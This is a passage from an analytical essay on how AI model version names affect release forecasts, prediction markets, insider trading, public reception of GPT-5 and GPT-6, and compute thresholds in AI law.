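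This is only weak evidence that the forecasters did badly. Even well-calibrated forecasters should see events happen before their lower quartile a quarter of the time. The three snapshots also come from largely the same people, so they amount to about one miss rather than three. With so few forecasters, the median was also unstable. It moved eleven weeks between October and November, when the number of forecasters rose by one.

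The forecasters' reasoning seems sensible. The gaps before GPT-4 and GPT-5 had been 34 and 29 months, and the median forecasts implied a wait of 19 to 22 months for GPT-6. Forecasters expected OpenAI to speed up but underestimated by how much, since the actual wait was 13 months. If OpenAI had named Astra GPT-5.7 instead of GPT-6, as it was reportedly still considering in August 2026, the same forecasts might have been about right.

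On Polymarket, the price of a GPT-6 release by June 2026 fell from 48% to 4%. Such prices tend to fall as a deadline approaches, so we can't tell how much of the drop was due to OpenAI's Spud model. In March, OpenAI had finished pre-training Spud, and Altman told employees to expect "a very strong model" within weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. He was right about the timing and didn't mention a version number.

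Barnett's market on Manifold stood at 9% in May. Two traders' comments show how predicting a model differs from predicting its name. One thought OpenAI would plausibly have finished training its next larger base model by the deadline. Another, apparently an automated account, bet against GPT-6 because the choice between that name and GPT-5.5 was "a marketing decision", even for a dramatically better model. If Spud was the new base model, both were right, but the market paid only the second trader because it depended on the name.

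In August 2026, traders could bet separately on Astra and on the name GPT-6. Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026) counted the model that OpenAI had announced on 1 August, whatever the company called it at release. In mid-August, traders gave that model a 78% chance of coming out by the end of September. Around then, Orrery listed GPT-6 at 43% for the same deadline.

Ideally, we could use these two prices to work out how likely traders thought the name was. No other model was likely to be called GPT-6 by then, so

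P(GPT-6 by September) ≈ P(Astra by September) × P(Astra is called GPT-6).

Dividing 43% by 78% gives a 55% chance of the name. But the GPT-6 price had dropped by 13.5 points in a day, and using the previous day's price gives 72%. Traders also put GPT-6 at 84% by the end of the year, which suggests many of them were more worried about a delay than about the name. Separating the two properly would require prices from the same moment and more trading than the few thousand dollars in the GPT-6 market.

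Astra launched earlier than most of these traders expected, as they had given it only a 40% chance of reaching the public by 15 September. Access rules also mattered here, because only selected organisations could use the model at first. This limited launch would have met Barnett's rules if those organisations were paying customers, but Polymarket didn't count private access, so its traders had to wait for the wider release.

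### Google and Anthropic

Release markets on other companies' models work similarly. Under Polymarket's rules for Google's Gemini 3.0, a product counted if it had that name or was recognised as a successor to Gemini 2.0, but Gemini 2.5 did not count. The market on a single release date, 17 November 2025, had a volume of $497,000 from 448 traders, according to Struct. For those traders, the exact date could matter more than anything about the model.

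Anthropic's names fit this template less well because the company puts another word before the number, as in Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The market on "Claude 5" by the end of June 2026 still resolved Yes, with $1.24 million in trading. Traders also bet on when Anthropic would release "a Claude Mythos model", with no number specified. Struct lists $1.21 million for the 9 June deadline and several hundred thousand dollars for each of several later deadlines. The outcomes of these bets did not depend on how good the models were.

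### Trading by insiders

Most people who know a release date and a product name in advance work for the company or its partners. They can profit from that knowledge on a market where anyone can open an account under a pseudonym.

Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets. The company told Wired that its policies forbid staff from using confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't identify the employee or the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether they involved a model's release date.

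Unusual Whales, a financial data company, looked for suspicious trades around OpenAI's announcements since March 2023. Using criteria such as account age and the amount staked, it flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. The pattern was clearest before OpenAI launched a web browser in 2025. Gizmodo reports that in the 40 hours before the launch, 13 accounts with no earlier activity bet a total of $309,486 on its date. A lucky or well-informed outsider could have made any one of these bets, but 13 new accounts making them in under two days is unlikely to be a coincidence.

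Model releases have also raised suspicions of insider trading. In the week before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that the company would launch a new model by 13 December. Four of them together made more than $13,000, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*.

An account called AlphaRaccoon won more than $150,000 in November 2025 by picking the exact launch day of Gemini 3.0, according to Gizmodo. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with using that account to trade on confidential company data. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million. According to Fortune (2026), the bets in the complaint were on Google's most popular searches of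 the year, which the company had not yet published, so the charges are not evidence that anyone traded illegally on Gemini's release.

Insiders can make market prices more accurate, and Polymarket's operators initially welcomed them for something like this reason. Someone planning for a launch benefits if the price jumps two days before it. But the extra accuracy isn't very useful to people who care about AI progress, because an employee who knows that the marketing department has chosen the name "GPT-6" can make money without having used the model.

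### What a correct release forecast is good for

Release questions are useful mainly because they are easy to settle. Checking OpenAI's website is usually enough, and people rarely need to argue about methods. This also makes the questions good practice for forecasters, who find out fairly soon whether they were right and can build a record over many launches.

Release predictions are also useful for planning. A software company that depends on GPT-5 needs to know when its customers will start asking for GPT-6. A group that tests models for dangerous capabilities needs staff available when a new model comes out, and a rival may want to avoid launching in the same week. The name often matters for these purposes because customers and journalists respond to it.

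Leaving the version number out of a question makes it less dependent on marketing but can make it harder to settle. Polymarket's *Will OpenAI release a new frontier model by...?* names no version, so someone has to decide what counts as a "frontier model". Traders gave an 83% chance of a release by the end of June 2026. The timing rule also caused trouble, because OpenAI gave selected users a preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June but did not release it generally until 9 July, nine days after the deadline.

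FutureSearch defines a "step change" as a four-week lead on most major benchmarks. It puts the chance that OpenAI achieves one at 17% by the end of March 2027, 46% by the end of that year and 62% by the end of 2028. These probabilities are much lower than for an ordinary release because, as FutureSearch points out, Anthropic or Google could launch a better model within the four weeks. The forecast is therefore about OpenAI's lead over its competitors, and the answer could be No in a year when every company made enormous progress.

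We learn from a correct forecast of a named release that the company had a model it was willing to sell and chose a particular name for it. GPT-5 remained unreleased from March 2023 until early August 2025. Over roughly the same period, the time horizon METR measured for OpenAI's best models rose from 5 minutes to about an hour and a half, with o3 reaching the higher figure. A forecaster who always answered No to the 2023 and 2024 release questions could have scored very well without knowing about this increase.

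The opposite mistake is to treat a release as proof of a large step in capability. Someone who correctly predicted that GPT-6 would be released in early September 2026 would still not have known that it would launch level with GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's main index, or that it would soon score higher than Sol on harder tests.

Even a delay can be hard to interpret. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that early tests could not rule out "critical" cyberattack capabilities in Astra, and it expanded its security testing. According to Polymarket, this made traders less sure of a quick release. A late launch would normally look like slow progress, but the reason to expect one in this case was that the model might be too capable to release safely.

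## How version names shape public and expert expectations

People had talked about GPT-5 for more than two years when OpenAI released it in August 2025, so by then many of them had firm expectations. Quite a few called it a disappointment, and several newspapers and magazines asked whether AI progress had stalled. Research on how numbers influence judgement explains part of this reaction. OpenAI's promises and people's choice of models to compare GPT-5 with explain much of the rest.

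### Anchoring, extrapolation and hype

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that people often make estimates by starting from an initial value and adjusting it too little, a bias called anchoring. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

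The starting value can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median answer was 2,250. Students who saw the same product written from 1 up to 8 gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then guessed upwards, which left both groups much too low.

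People could expect a big step from GPT-5 without anchoring on its number. Someone who had watched two large steps and expected a third was extrapolating, which is reasonable as long as the same process produces each step. A person who extrapolates will change the forecast on learning that the process has changed. Someone who expected a leap because OpenAI promised one was believing a seller's hype. Anchoring is stranger. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, participants could see that the number they spun had nothing to do with African countries' share of UN membership, but it still moved their estimates of that share.

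All three would have raised expectations of GPT-5, so we can't tell from its reception how much the number contributed. Measuring that would require changing the name while keeping everything else the same, as marketing researchers have done with cameras and printers.

### Experiments on numbered product names

Gunasti and Ross (2010), in *How and When Alphanumeric Brand Names Affect Consumer Preferences*, asked 51 undergraduates to choose between two cameras and between two copiers. Neither option in a pair was clearly better, and the researchers switched which one had the higher model number. Participants chose one camera 64% of the time when it had the higher number and 31% of the time when it had the lower one. For one of the copiers, the figures were 55% and 23%.

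The researchers then tested the effect on a choice that had a right answer. They offered 74 students the chance to win one of two Hewlett-Packard printers and showed them sample pages, on which one printer was visibly worse. With no model numbers, 23% chose the worse printer. When the researchers called it the HP 530 and the better one the HP 210, 53% chose the worse printer, despite the difference they could see on paper. A third group first saw printers from other companies whose higher numbers did go with better pages, and 78% of that group chose the worse printer. Each group had about 25 students, so the effect of the numbers alone could plausibly be anywhere from a few percentage points to more than fifty.

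Numbers don't always have this effect. Yan and Duclos (2013), in *Making sense of numbers*, found that a number in a brand name acts as an anchor mainly when it seems relevant to the judgement and people judge superficially. In another of Gunasti and Ross's experiments, with 198 students, model numbers had no detectable influence on choices between pairs of jeans, but did influence choices between hologram devices, a product the students knew nothing about.

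Shoham, Moldovan and Steinhart (2018) found in *Mind the gap* that a product appeals more when its version number goes from 2.4 to 3 than when it goes from 2 to 3, although the second change is larger. They argue that the decimal makes people imagine a fine-grained scale with whole numbers as its boundaries, so reaching 3 looks like entering a new category. The effect appeared when people didn't know what the numbers meant. OpenAI's customers didn't know either when the company went from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, or later from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.

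A sequential number can lead people to expect less change than a new name would. *How to Brand a Next-Generation Product* (Nobel, 2012) describes a study in which three business school professors, Marco Bertini, John Gourville and Elie Ofek, showed 78 people the names of seven successive printers and asked how much each model was likely to change. One group saw names running from 2300W to 2900W. For the other group, the fifth printer was called MagiColor instead of 2700W, and people expected much greater change from it. They took a new name to mean new features and the next number to mean better performance on existing ones.

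In a follow-up, the researchers reversed the task and asked people to name the next in a line of satellite navigation devices. When the new device only improved existing features, 61% preferred the next number in the sequence. When it had several new features, 66% preferred a new name.

If the result of the printer experiment applied directly to AI, "GPT-5" should have suggested a modest upgrade, and o1, the name OpenAI gave its first reasoning model, should have suggested a big change. Many people expected the reverse, probably because they remembered how much GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved on earlier models. The printers in the experiment had no such history. This suggests that extrapolation from past releases raised expectations of GPT-5 more than the number itself did.

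Gunasti and Ross's findings may not apply to people who test AI models for a living, who have far more information than the participants, students making quick choices about gadgets. Students who enjoy effortful thinking were less likely to use "higher is better" as a shortcut, but even they relied on the number when the hologram devices' specifications were incomplete. Before a launch, everyone outside the company, including experts, lacks the next model's specifications.

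### Experiments with AI labels

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with language models in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. Each of 162 participants worked with one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. A web page first introduced the model, sometimes falsely, so someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5, or the other way round. Participants then used the model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

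Before starting the tasks, people whose model had been oversold rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among people whose model had been undersold. Both groups' ratings became more accurate as they worked, and the gap narrowed. But after three tasks, the oversold group still rated its models higher, even though the study had assigned that group weaker models on average.

How the model was introduced had no clear effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model people actually used. The quality of the work also did not predict how people's opinions changed. The best predictors were whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they had become in using it.

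However, the web page also listed the model's release year and showed scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from seeing "GPT-5". The session was also short, and a programmer who uses a model every day for a month may well forget the introduction.

It's also unclear how reliably such effects last through even brief use. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI label made people expect better performance from a system. The label did not change how usable they found the system, how much work it seemed to take or how well they did with it.

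Morabito and colleagues' results only partly fit the reception of GPT-5. If opinions change according to whether a product meets expectations, a good model with an ambitious name can easily lose admirers on its first day. But people in the oversold group still ended up with the higher opinion, so the experiment doesn't imply that GPT-5 would have earned better ratings as "GPT-4.6", only that fewer people would have felt let down.

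### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI had promised a lot. Altman said the new model scared him and compared using it to having an adviser with a PhD in any subject. Just before the launch, he also posted an unexplained picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*.

The launch went badly, partly because the router failed and partly because OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning. Within weeks, New Scientist wrote that "GPT-5's modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down", the Financial Times asked "Is AI hitting a wall?" and the New Yorker asked whether AI would get much better. Futurism's *Long Way to The Top* said the release had landed with "a wet thud".

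Some of the complaints were about the version number. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, told the Financial Times that people had expected GPT-5 to be "something totally new". Wildeford assumed that OpenAI had given up on making a big enough leap and that the pressure to release something called GPT-5 had become too great.

He also thought the model was about as good as anyone should have expected. It matched the existing trend in most of the tests he checked. In his view, only people with unrealistic expectations had reason to be disappointed.

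On LMArena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them, GPT-5 placed first, slightly ahead of Google's Gemini. Wildeford gives this result little weight because he thinks typical voters can no longer tell a good model from a great one. That is a fair criticism of LMArena as a test of capability, but the result does suggest that ordinary users who didn't know they were reading GPT-5's answers found nothing wrong with them.

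### What people compared GPT-5 with

In Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that the gloomy articles had compared the models unfairly. People remembered GPT-4 as a huge advance because they compared it with GPT-3, which was almost three years older. But they compared GPT-5 with o3 and rivals' models released in the previous few months. Even at a constant pace, a few months of progress will look smaller than three years of it.

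The argument for a slowdown went roughly like this:

1. GPT-4 was far better than what came before it.
2. GPT-5 is only slightly better than what came before it.
3. So AI is progressing more slowly than it used to.

Both premises are true, but "what came before it" covers a different length of time in each, and calculating a rate of progress requires dividing by that time. From o3 to GPT-5, METR's time horizon grew at a rate of one doubling every six and a half months, close to the long-run average of about seven. That is slower than the pace of AI models in general in 2025, and METR's estimate for GPT-5 is uncertain enough to hide either a slowdown or an acceleration, but progress certainly did not stop.

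The timing of GPT-4's release also, by accident, made its advance look more sudden. OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4 when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with GPT-3.5, which used technology nearly a year old. Users who switched to GPT-4 in March 2023 went from a model with a time horizon of 36 seconds to one with a horizon of 5 minutes. This was an eightfold jump in three and a half months, although the underlying progress had taken much longer. Competition later pushed developers to release models almost as soon as they were ready, so users got the same progress in smaller steps.

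The New Scientist reporter compared like with like, the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but he told Obsolete he had used MMLU and HumanEval. GPT-4's scores on those benchmarks were already too high for GPT-5 to improve by as much as GPT-4 had. On a newer composite of benchmarks with more room for improvement, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69.

Lovely thinks the second generation of reasoning models, which OpenAI announced in December 2024, would have seemed more worthy of the name GPT-5. If OpenAI had given them that name and called the August 2025 model GPT-5.1, the models and their dates would have been the same. But the Financial Times probably would not have responded to GPT-5.1 by asking whether AI was hitting a wall.

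Comparing GPT-5 with recent rivals is still useful for some purposes. A company choosing a model in August 2025 needed to know whether GPT-5 was better than Claude, which depended on the task. How far GPT-5 had come since GPT-3 was irrelevant to that choice.

### Reasons to be disappointed anyway

People who judged GPT-5 by OpenAI's claims had reason to be unimpressed. Wildeford reported that it scored below Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and failed to beat Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. A professional mathematician and a leading election forecaster whose judgement he trusts found little improvement in their own fields. OpenAI's promise of an expert in every subject also led regular o3 users to expect much more than they got.

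Altman later explained that OpenAI could have built another giant model but didn't have enough chips to serve everyone who would want it, so it aimed for a very good model that was cheap to run. This was a sensible business decision, and Altman said soon after the launch that business demand for OpenAI's models had doubled. But he could have explained the aim beforehand, and critics understandably believed the advertising.

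OpenAI's preview of o3 in December 2024 had persuaded some people that reasoning models might improve extremely fast in 2025. Wildeford pointed out that if they were right, GPT-5 should have been a leap, and it wasn't. The disappointing launch was fair evidence that AI was not speeding up as dramatically as some people had hoped, but not that it had stopped improving.

### Marcus and the missing GPT-5

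Sceptics of AI had also been using the name as a milestone. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has long argued that making language models bigger won't lead to artificial general intelligence. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (19 February 2025), he wrote that the industry had invested around half a trillion dollars in an idea that had failed.

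OpenAI released GPT-4.5 eight days later, and Marcus called it a "nothing burger". He listed what the half-trillion dollars had not produced, including large profits, a viable business model and a lasting advantage for any company, and ended the list with "still no GPT-5".

Most items on that list are facts about the industry, but the last depends largely on a product name. If OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 as GPT-5, as it reportedly once planned, Marcus would have had to drop that item the day he wrote about the model, even though the model would have been no better.

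A more careful version of Marcus's point holds up well. OpenAI apparently held back the GPT-5 name because a much larger training run had improved the model less than the company wanted. The lack of a GPT-5 was therefore some evidence that larger pre-training runs no longer improved models as much as they once had, and OpenAI's turn towards post-training supports this. Marcus also allowed, in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, that scaling was useful, just not "the whole answer".

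But the lack of a model named GPT-5 was very weak evidence about overall AI progress, since o3, released less than two months later, already had most of GPT-5's gain in time horizon over GPT-4.

Marcus had also written that he wouldn't be surprised if 2025 brought nothing "worthy of the GPT-5 name". This prediction is hard to score. OpenAI released a GPT-5 that year, but whether it was worthy of the name depends on what one thinks the name should mean, and Marcus and OpenAI plainly disagreed about that.

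After GPT-5 launched, Marcus told the Financial Times that it had been the central icon of the scaling approach and that it hadn't worked. But GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so the result couldn't show what happens when a company makes its model bigger. Marcus expected the name to mark a test of scaling, and enthusiasts expected it to mark a leap, because the names GPT-3 and GPT-4 had marked both.

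Version names once carried real information about capability, so forecasting from them differs from anchoring on an arbitrary number. It more closely resembles the multiplication experiment in Tversky and Kahneman's "Judgment under Uncertainty", in which students had time to work out only the first few steps of a long product before estimating the answer. Those steps were correct, but the students relied on them too heavily when estimating the rest.

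### Claimed effects on policy

Lovely also argued that the reception had consequences in Washington. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and that AGI was overhyped. According to Obsolete, Trump decided shortly afterwards to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. The US government had blocked those sales. The H20 is much worse than Nvidia's best chips at training models but still very good at running them.

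The order of events does not support the idea that GPT-5 changed this policy:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The US government requires licences for H20 sales to China, which in effect blocks them |
| 14 July | Nvidia says the government has assured it that it will get the licences |
| 7 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 9 August | Sacks publishes his post |
| 11 August | Trump confirms that Nvidia will pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales |

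The government reversed its position more than three weeks before anyone outside OpenAI and its partners could judge GPT-5. Only the financial terms became public after Sacks's post, and there is no sign that reviews of GPT-5 influenced them.

A think-tank researcher told the Financial Times that the Trump administration was now helping other countries adopt American AI, probably because it had come to think a sudden takeoff to AGI was less likely. He may be right about the belief, but GPT-5 didn't prompt it, because the policy was already in place before the model launched. Trump had announced a deal on AI chips with the United Arab Emirates in May and signed an executive order promoting exports of American AI on 23 July, two weeks before the launch.

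There is better evidence that the launch changed what people in Washington were saying. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, was struck by how many of them were already asking what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure", a description he disagreed with. Officials who already opposed restrictions on AI gained a convenient example. That could have made later restrictions harder to pass, but Lovely doesn't identify any decision that someone made differently because of GPT-5.

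The press coverage became less balanced in at least one case. The Financial Times quoted Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, as saying it made sense for people to focus more on applications than on abstract ideas like AGI, but left out his next sentence, which said the technology was still advancing very rapidly. The newspaper added the sentence after Brundage complained.

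### Whether experts changed their forecasts

Forecasters who published their reasoning reacted much less than the press did. Wildeford's median date for AGI was 2033 both before and after the launch of GPT-5. He wrote that the model was neither a disappointment that should make people expect slower progress nor a reason to expect AGI sooner.

ryan_greenblatt did move towards somewhat later dates. He had seen good arguments that 2025 might bring very fast progress, and by August it had brought progress only a little faster than before. His update drew on the whole year's models, so it would probably have been similar if OpenAI had given GPT-5 another name.

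Two forecasters can't represent a profession, and both follow AI far more closely than most self-described experts. Still, it makes sense that they were hard to surprise. Wildeford had written down a forecast of GPT-5's time horizon, with a range around it, and could check whether the actual time horizon fell within that range. Someone who had predicted only that "GPT-5 will be amazing" could check that only against the general reaction during launch week.

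### GPT-6 Astra

The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 resembled the GPT-5 launch of August 2025 in several ways. OpenAI again made very large claims, and on the first day Astra only matched GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's main index. Critics could have made the same criticisms they made of GPT-5.

Axios and Franzen instead put OpenAI's slogan, "Welcome to the AGI era", in their headlines. Two launch-day headlines are weak evidence of how the public received the model in the following weeks, and quoting a slogan doesn't mean agreeing with it. But there are reasons to expect a milder reaction than the one to GPT-5. People had waited less than half as long for GPT-6, and frequent point releases had got them used to small steps. GPT-6 also arrived earlier than the Metaculus crowd had expected, whereas GPT-5 had seemed overdue for a year. And many of the keenest users would have noticed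 Astra's gains in programming immediately.

GPT-5 had the larger increase in time horizon over the previous whole-numbered version, so the size of the improvement doesn't explain a difference in mood.

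## Warnings tied to model names and thresholds tied to training compute

Three widely read statements about what should or would come after GPT-4 appeared within eight days in March 2023, just after its release. All three used a version number, but only one author made his conclusion depend on how large the next step would be.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 already existed, so it could serve as a point of comparison, but the letter didn't explain how to tell whether one system is more powerful than another.

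On 27 March the start-up founder Siqi Chen (2023) wrote on Twitter that he had been told GPT-5 would finish training that December and that OpenAI "expects it to achieve agi". In a follow-up he said that some people at the company believed this, but that it wasn't the consensus there. His claim included a product name and a date but no condition on the model's capability.

Two days later, Time magazine published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for about two decades that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) explained that he hadn't signed the letter because it was "asking for too little". He thought nobody understood GPT-4 well enough to be sure that it wasn't self-aware. If GPT-5 was as big a step from GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been from GPT-3, he believed people could no longer justifiably say that GPT-5 was even "probably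 not" self-aware.

Yudkowsky's condition was sensible, but he gave no unit for measuring the step. Training compute rose 67-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but only about 2.5-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so the condition failed by that measure. It nearly held when measured by METR's time horizons, which rose 33-fold and then 27-fold over the same two steps.

### Altman's reply

Altman responded to the letter at an MIT event on 13 April 2023. He said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, and that an earlier version of the letter had included the claim that it was. He complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023). He added that OpenAI was doing "other things on top of GPT-4", which had "all sorts of safety issues" that the letter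 didn't cover.

According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023), Altman probably meant plugins, which OpenAI had introduced a few weeks earlier. Plugins let GPT-4 look things up on the internet, run the programs it wrote and take actions on a user's behalf. A model that can run its own program gets the error messages and can try again, so it can finish tasks it would otherwise get wrong. Adding plugins doesn't require a new training run or change the model's parameters. A laboratory could therefore have kept to a pause on training anything stronger than GPT-4 and still kept selling more capable systems.

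A pause on "GPT-5" would have constrained OpenAI even less. On 16 May, Altman told a US Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans in the next six months to train the model that would become GPT-5. The letter's minimum pause was also six months, so OpenAI could apparently have promised not to train GPT-5 for that long without changing its plans. In early June, Altman said the company was "nowhere close" to starting, although work on Orion had reportedly begun by then.

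Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet* noted that a company can make its technology more capable without releasing a higher-numbered version, as Vincent had also argued in The Verge. So Altman's denial that there was a GPT-5 was little comfort to anyone worried about capability. To his credit, he raised the safety issues with GPT-4 himself.

### When the named product turns out to be harmless

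A warning about a named model can also seem refuted when that model comes out and nothing terrible happens. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People warned that GPT-5 might be dangerous.
2. OpenAI released GPT-5, and no catastrophe followed.
3. So the people who gave the warning were wrong about AI.

Contrary to Chen's claim, GPT-5 did not finish training in December 2023, and OpenAI didn't present it as AGI when it came out in August 2025. The company presented GPT-6 Astra as AGI a year later.

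Yudkowsky's warning about GPT-5 applied only if the model was a giant step up from GPT-4. He didn't predict that GPT-5 would cause a catastrophe, so anyone who cites it as evidence against him has to show that the step was that large. Still, critics have reason to be annoyed, because someone who attaches a vague condition to every warning can never be proved wrong. A condition such as "if GPT-5 takes 100 times GPT-4's training compute" would have made the warning falsifiable and protected Yudkowsky from unfair refutation.

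People were already proposing limits on training compute. The letter's signatories endorsed OpenAI's statement that the most advanced projects should at some point agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". Yudkowsky wanted governments to cap the compute used in any training run worldwide, and to lower the cap over the years as training methods became more efficient.

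### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have since written compute thresholds into several laws, but these trigger duties rather than cap training. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, or change the threshold.

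California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of these models must publish information about them and report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's recent disclosures. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is above the European threshold but only a fifth of California's.

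In mid-2025, before GPT-5 came out, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Another 22 were probably below that threshold, but Epoch couldn't confidently rule them out. Of the 25 models on the list with numerical compute estimates, only two were above 10²⁶ FLOP: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Claude Opus 4, at a "speculative" 1.5 × 10²⁶.

### Compute as a unit

Training compute meets the first two requirements for a forecasting unit much better than version numbers do. A FLOP is the same amount of arithmetic in 2026 as it was in 2022. The steps also have a known size, because compute is a ratio scale in Stevens's sense. A run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is twice as large as a run of 2 × 10²⁵, whichever company did the training. People can disagree over which computation to count, but a law or a forecasting question can specify that in a sentence.

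Developers have less control over training compute than over names. They choose how much to use, but can't change that amount with an announcement. However, they usually keep the figure secret. OpenAI left training compute out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 compute estimates as high-precision, and none is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

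When a company reveals too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI often estimates it from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating compute to score on each benchmark, using models whose compute is known, and then uses the curves to convert the model's scores into compute estimates. In tests on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-v2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

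An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5's training compute as 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below California's threshold. Karpathy's remark that its pre-training took ten times GPT-4's compute implies about 2 × 10²⁶, which is above it. Inflection said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold of 10²⁵. But Epoch AI listed the model at 10²⁵ because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model that had used that much compute.

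Estimates from benchmark scores also can't help anyone find out whether compute predicts capability, because the method assumes that it does.

### Strong models below the threshold

The biggest problem is the fourth requirement, that a unit should track what people care about. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes the passage, "In many cases they used considerably less," and adds that the figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov, who tried to date GPT-5 from its expected compute, replied there that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that he thinks Fable and Mythos, and probably Opus 5.5, may well have used more.

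Grok-3, released in February 2025, was trained with more than four times the compute limit that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed under. California's definition of a frontier model includes Grok-3 but excludes some much more capable Claude models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. He thinks a developer that put no limits on its own research might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any single training run. It would still need enormous amounts of computing for experiments, data generation and reinforcement learning, so a company's total computing capacity may be a better guide to its prospects than its largest run.

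Post-training also matters, and for years it added very little to the total. The table below shows OpenAI's figures for pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. It also shows scores on AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's capability index. 机器之心 reports both sets.

| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
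| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o after better post-training. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, had the best pre-training of the four but scored 12 points below o3. A limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

When developers distill a model, training it on a stronger model's outputs, its own training run may use little compute even though its abilities come partly from the stronger model's compute-intensive run. Epoch AI addressed this possibility for Claude 3.5 Sonnet by quoting a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that no larger model was involved in its training.

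Training compute also leaves out reasoning at run time, although a higher effort setting can raise a model's scores without any further training.

Compute thresholds are still useful because a developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts, so a regulator can require safety measures in advance. Nobody knows exactly what a model can do until after training, and sometimes not for months. Compute is therefore a reasonable filter for deciding which models to examine closely, as long as nobody treats falling below the threshold as proof of safety.

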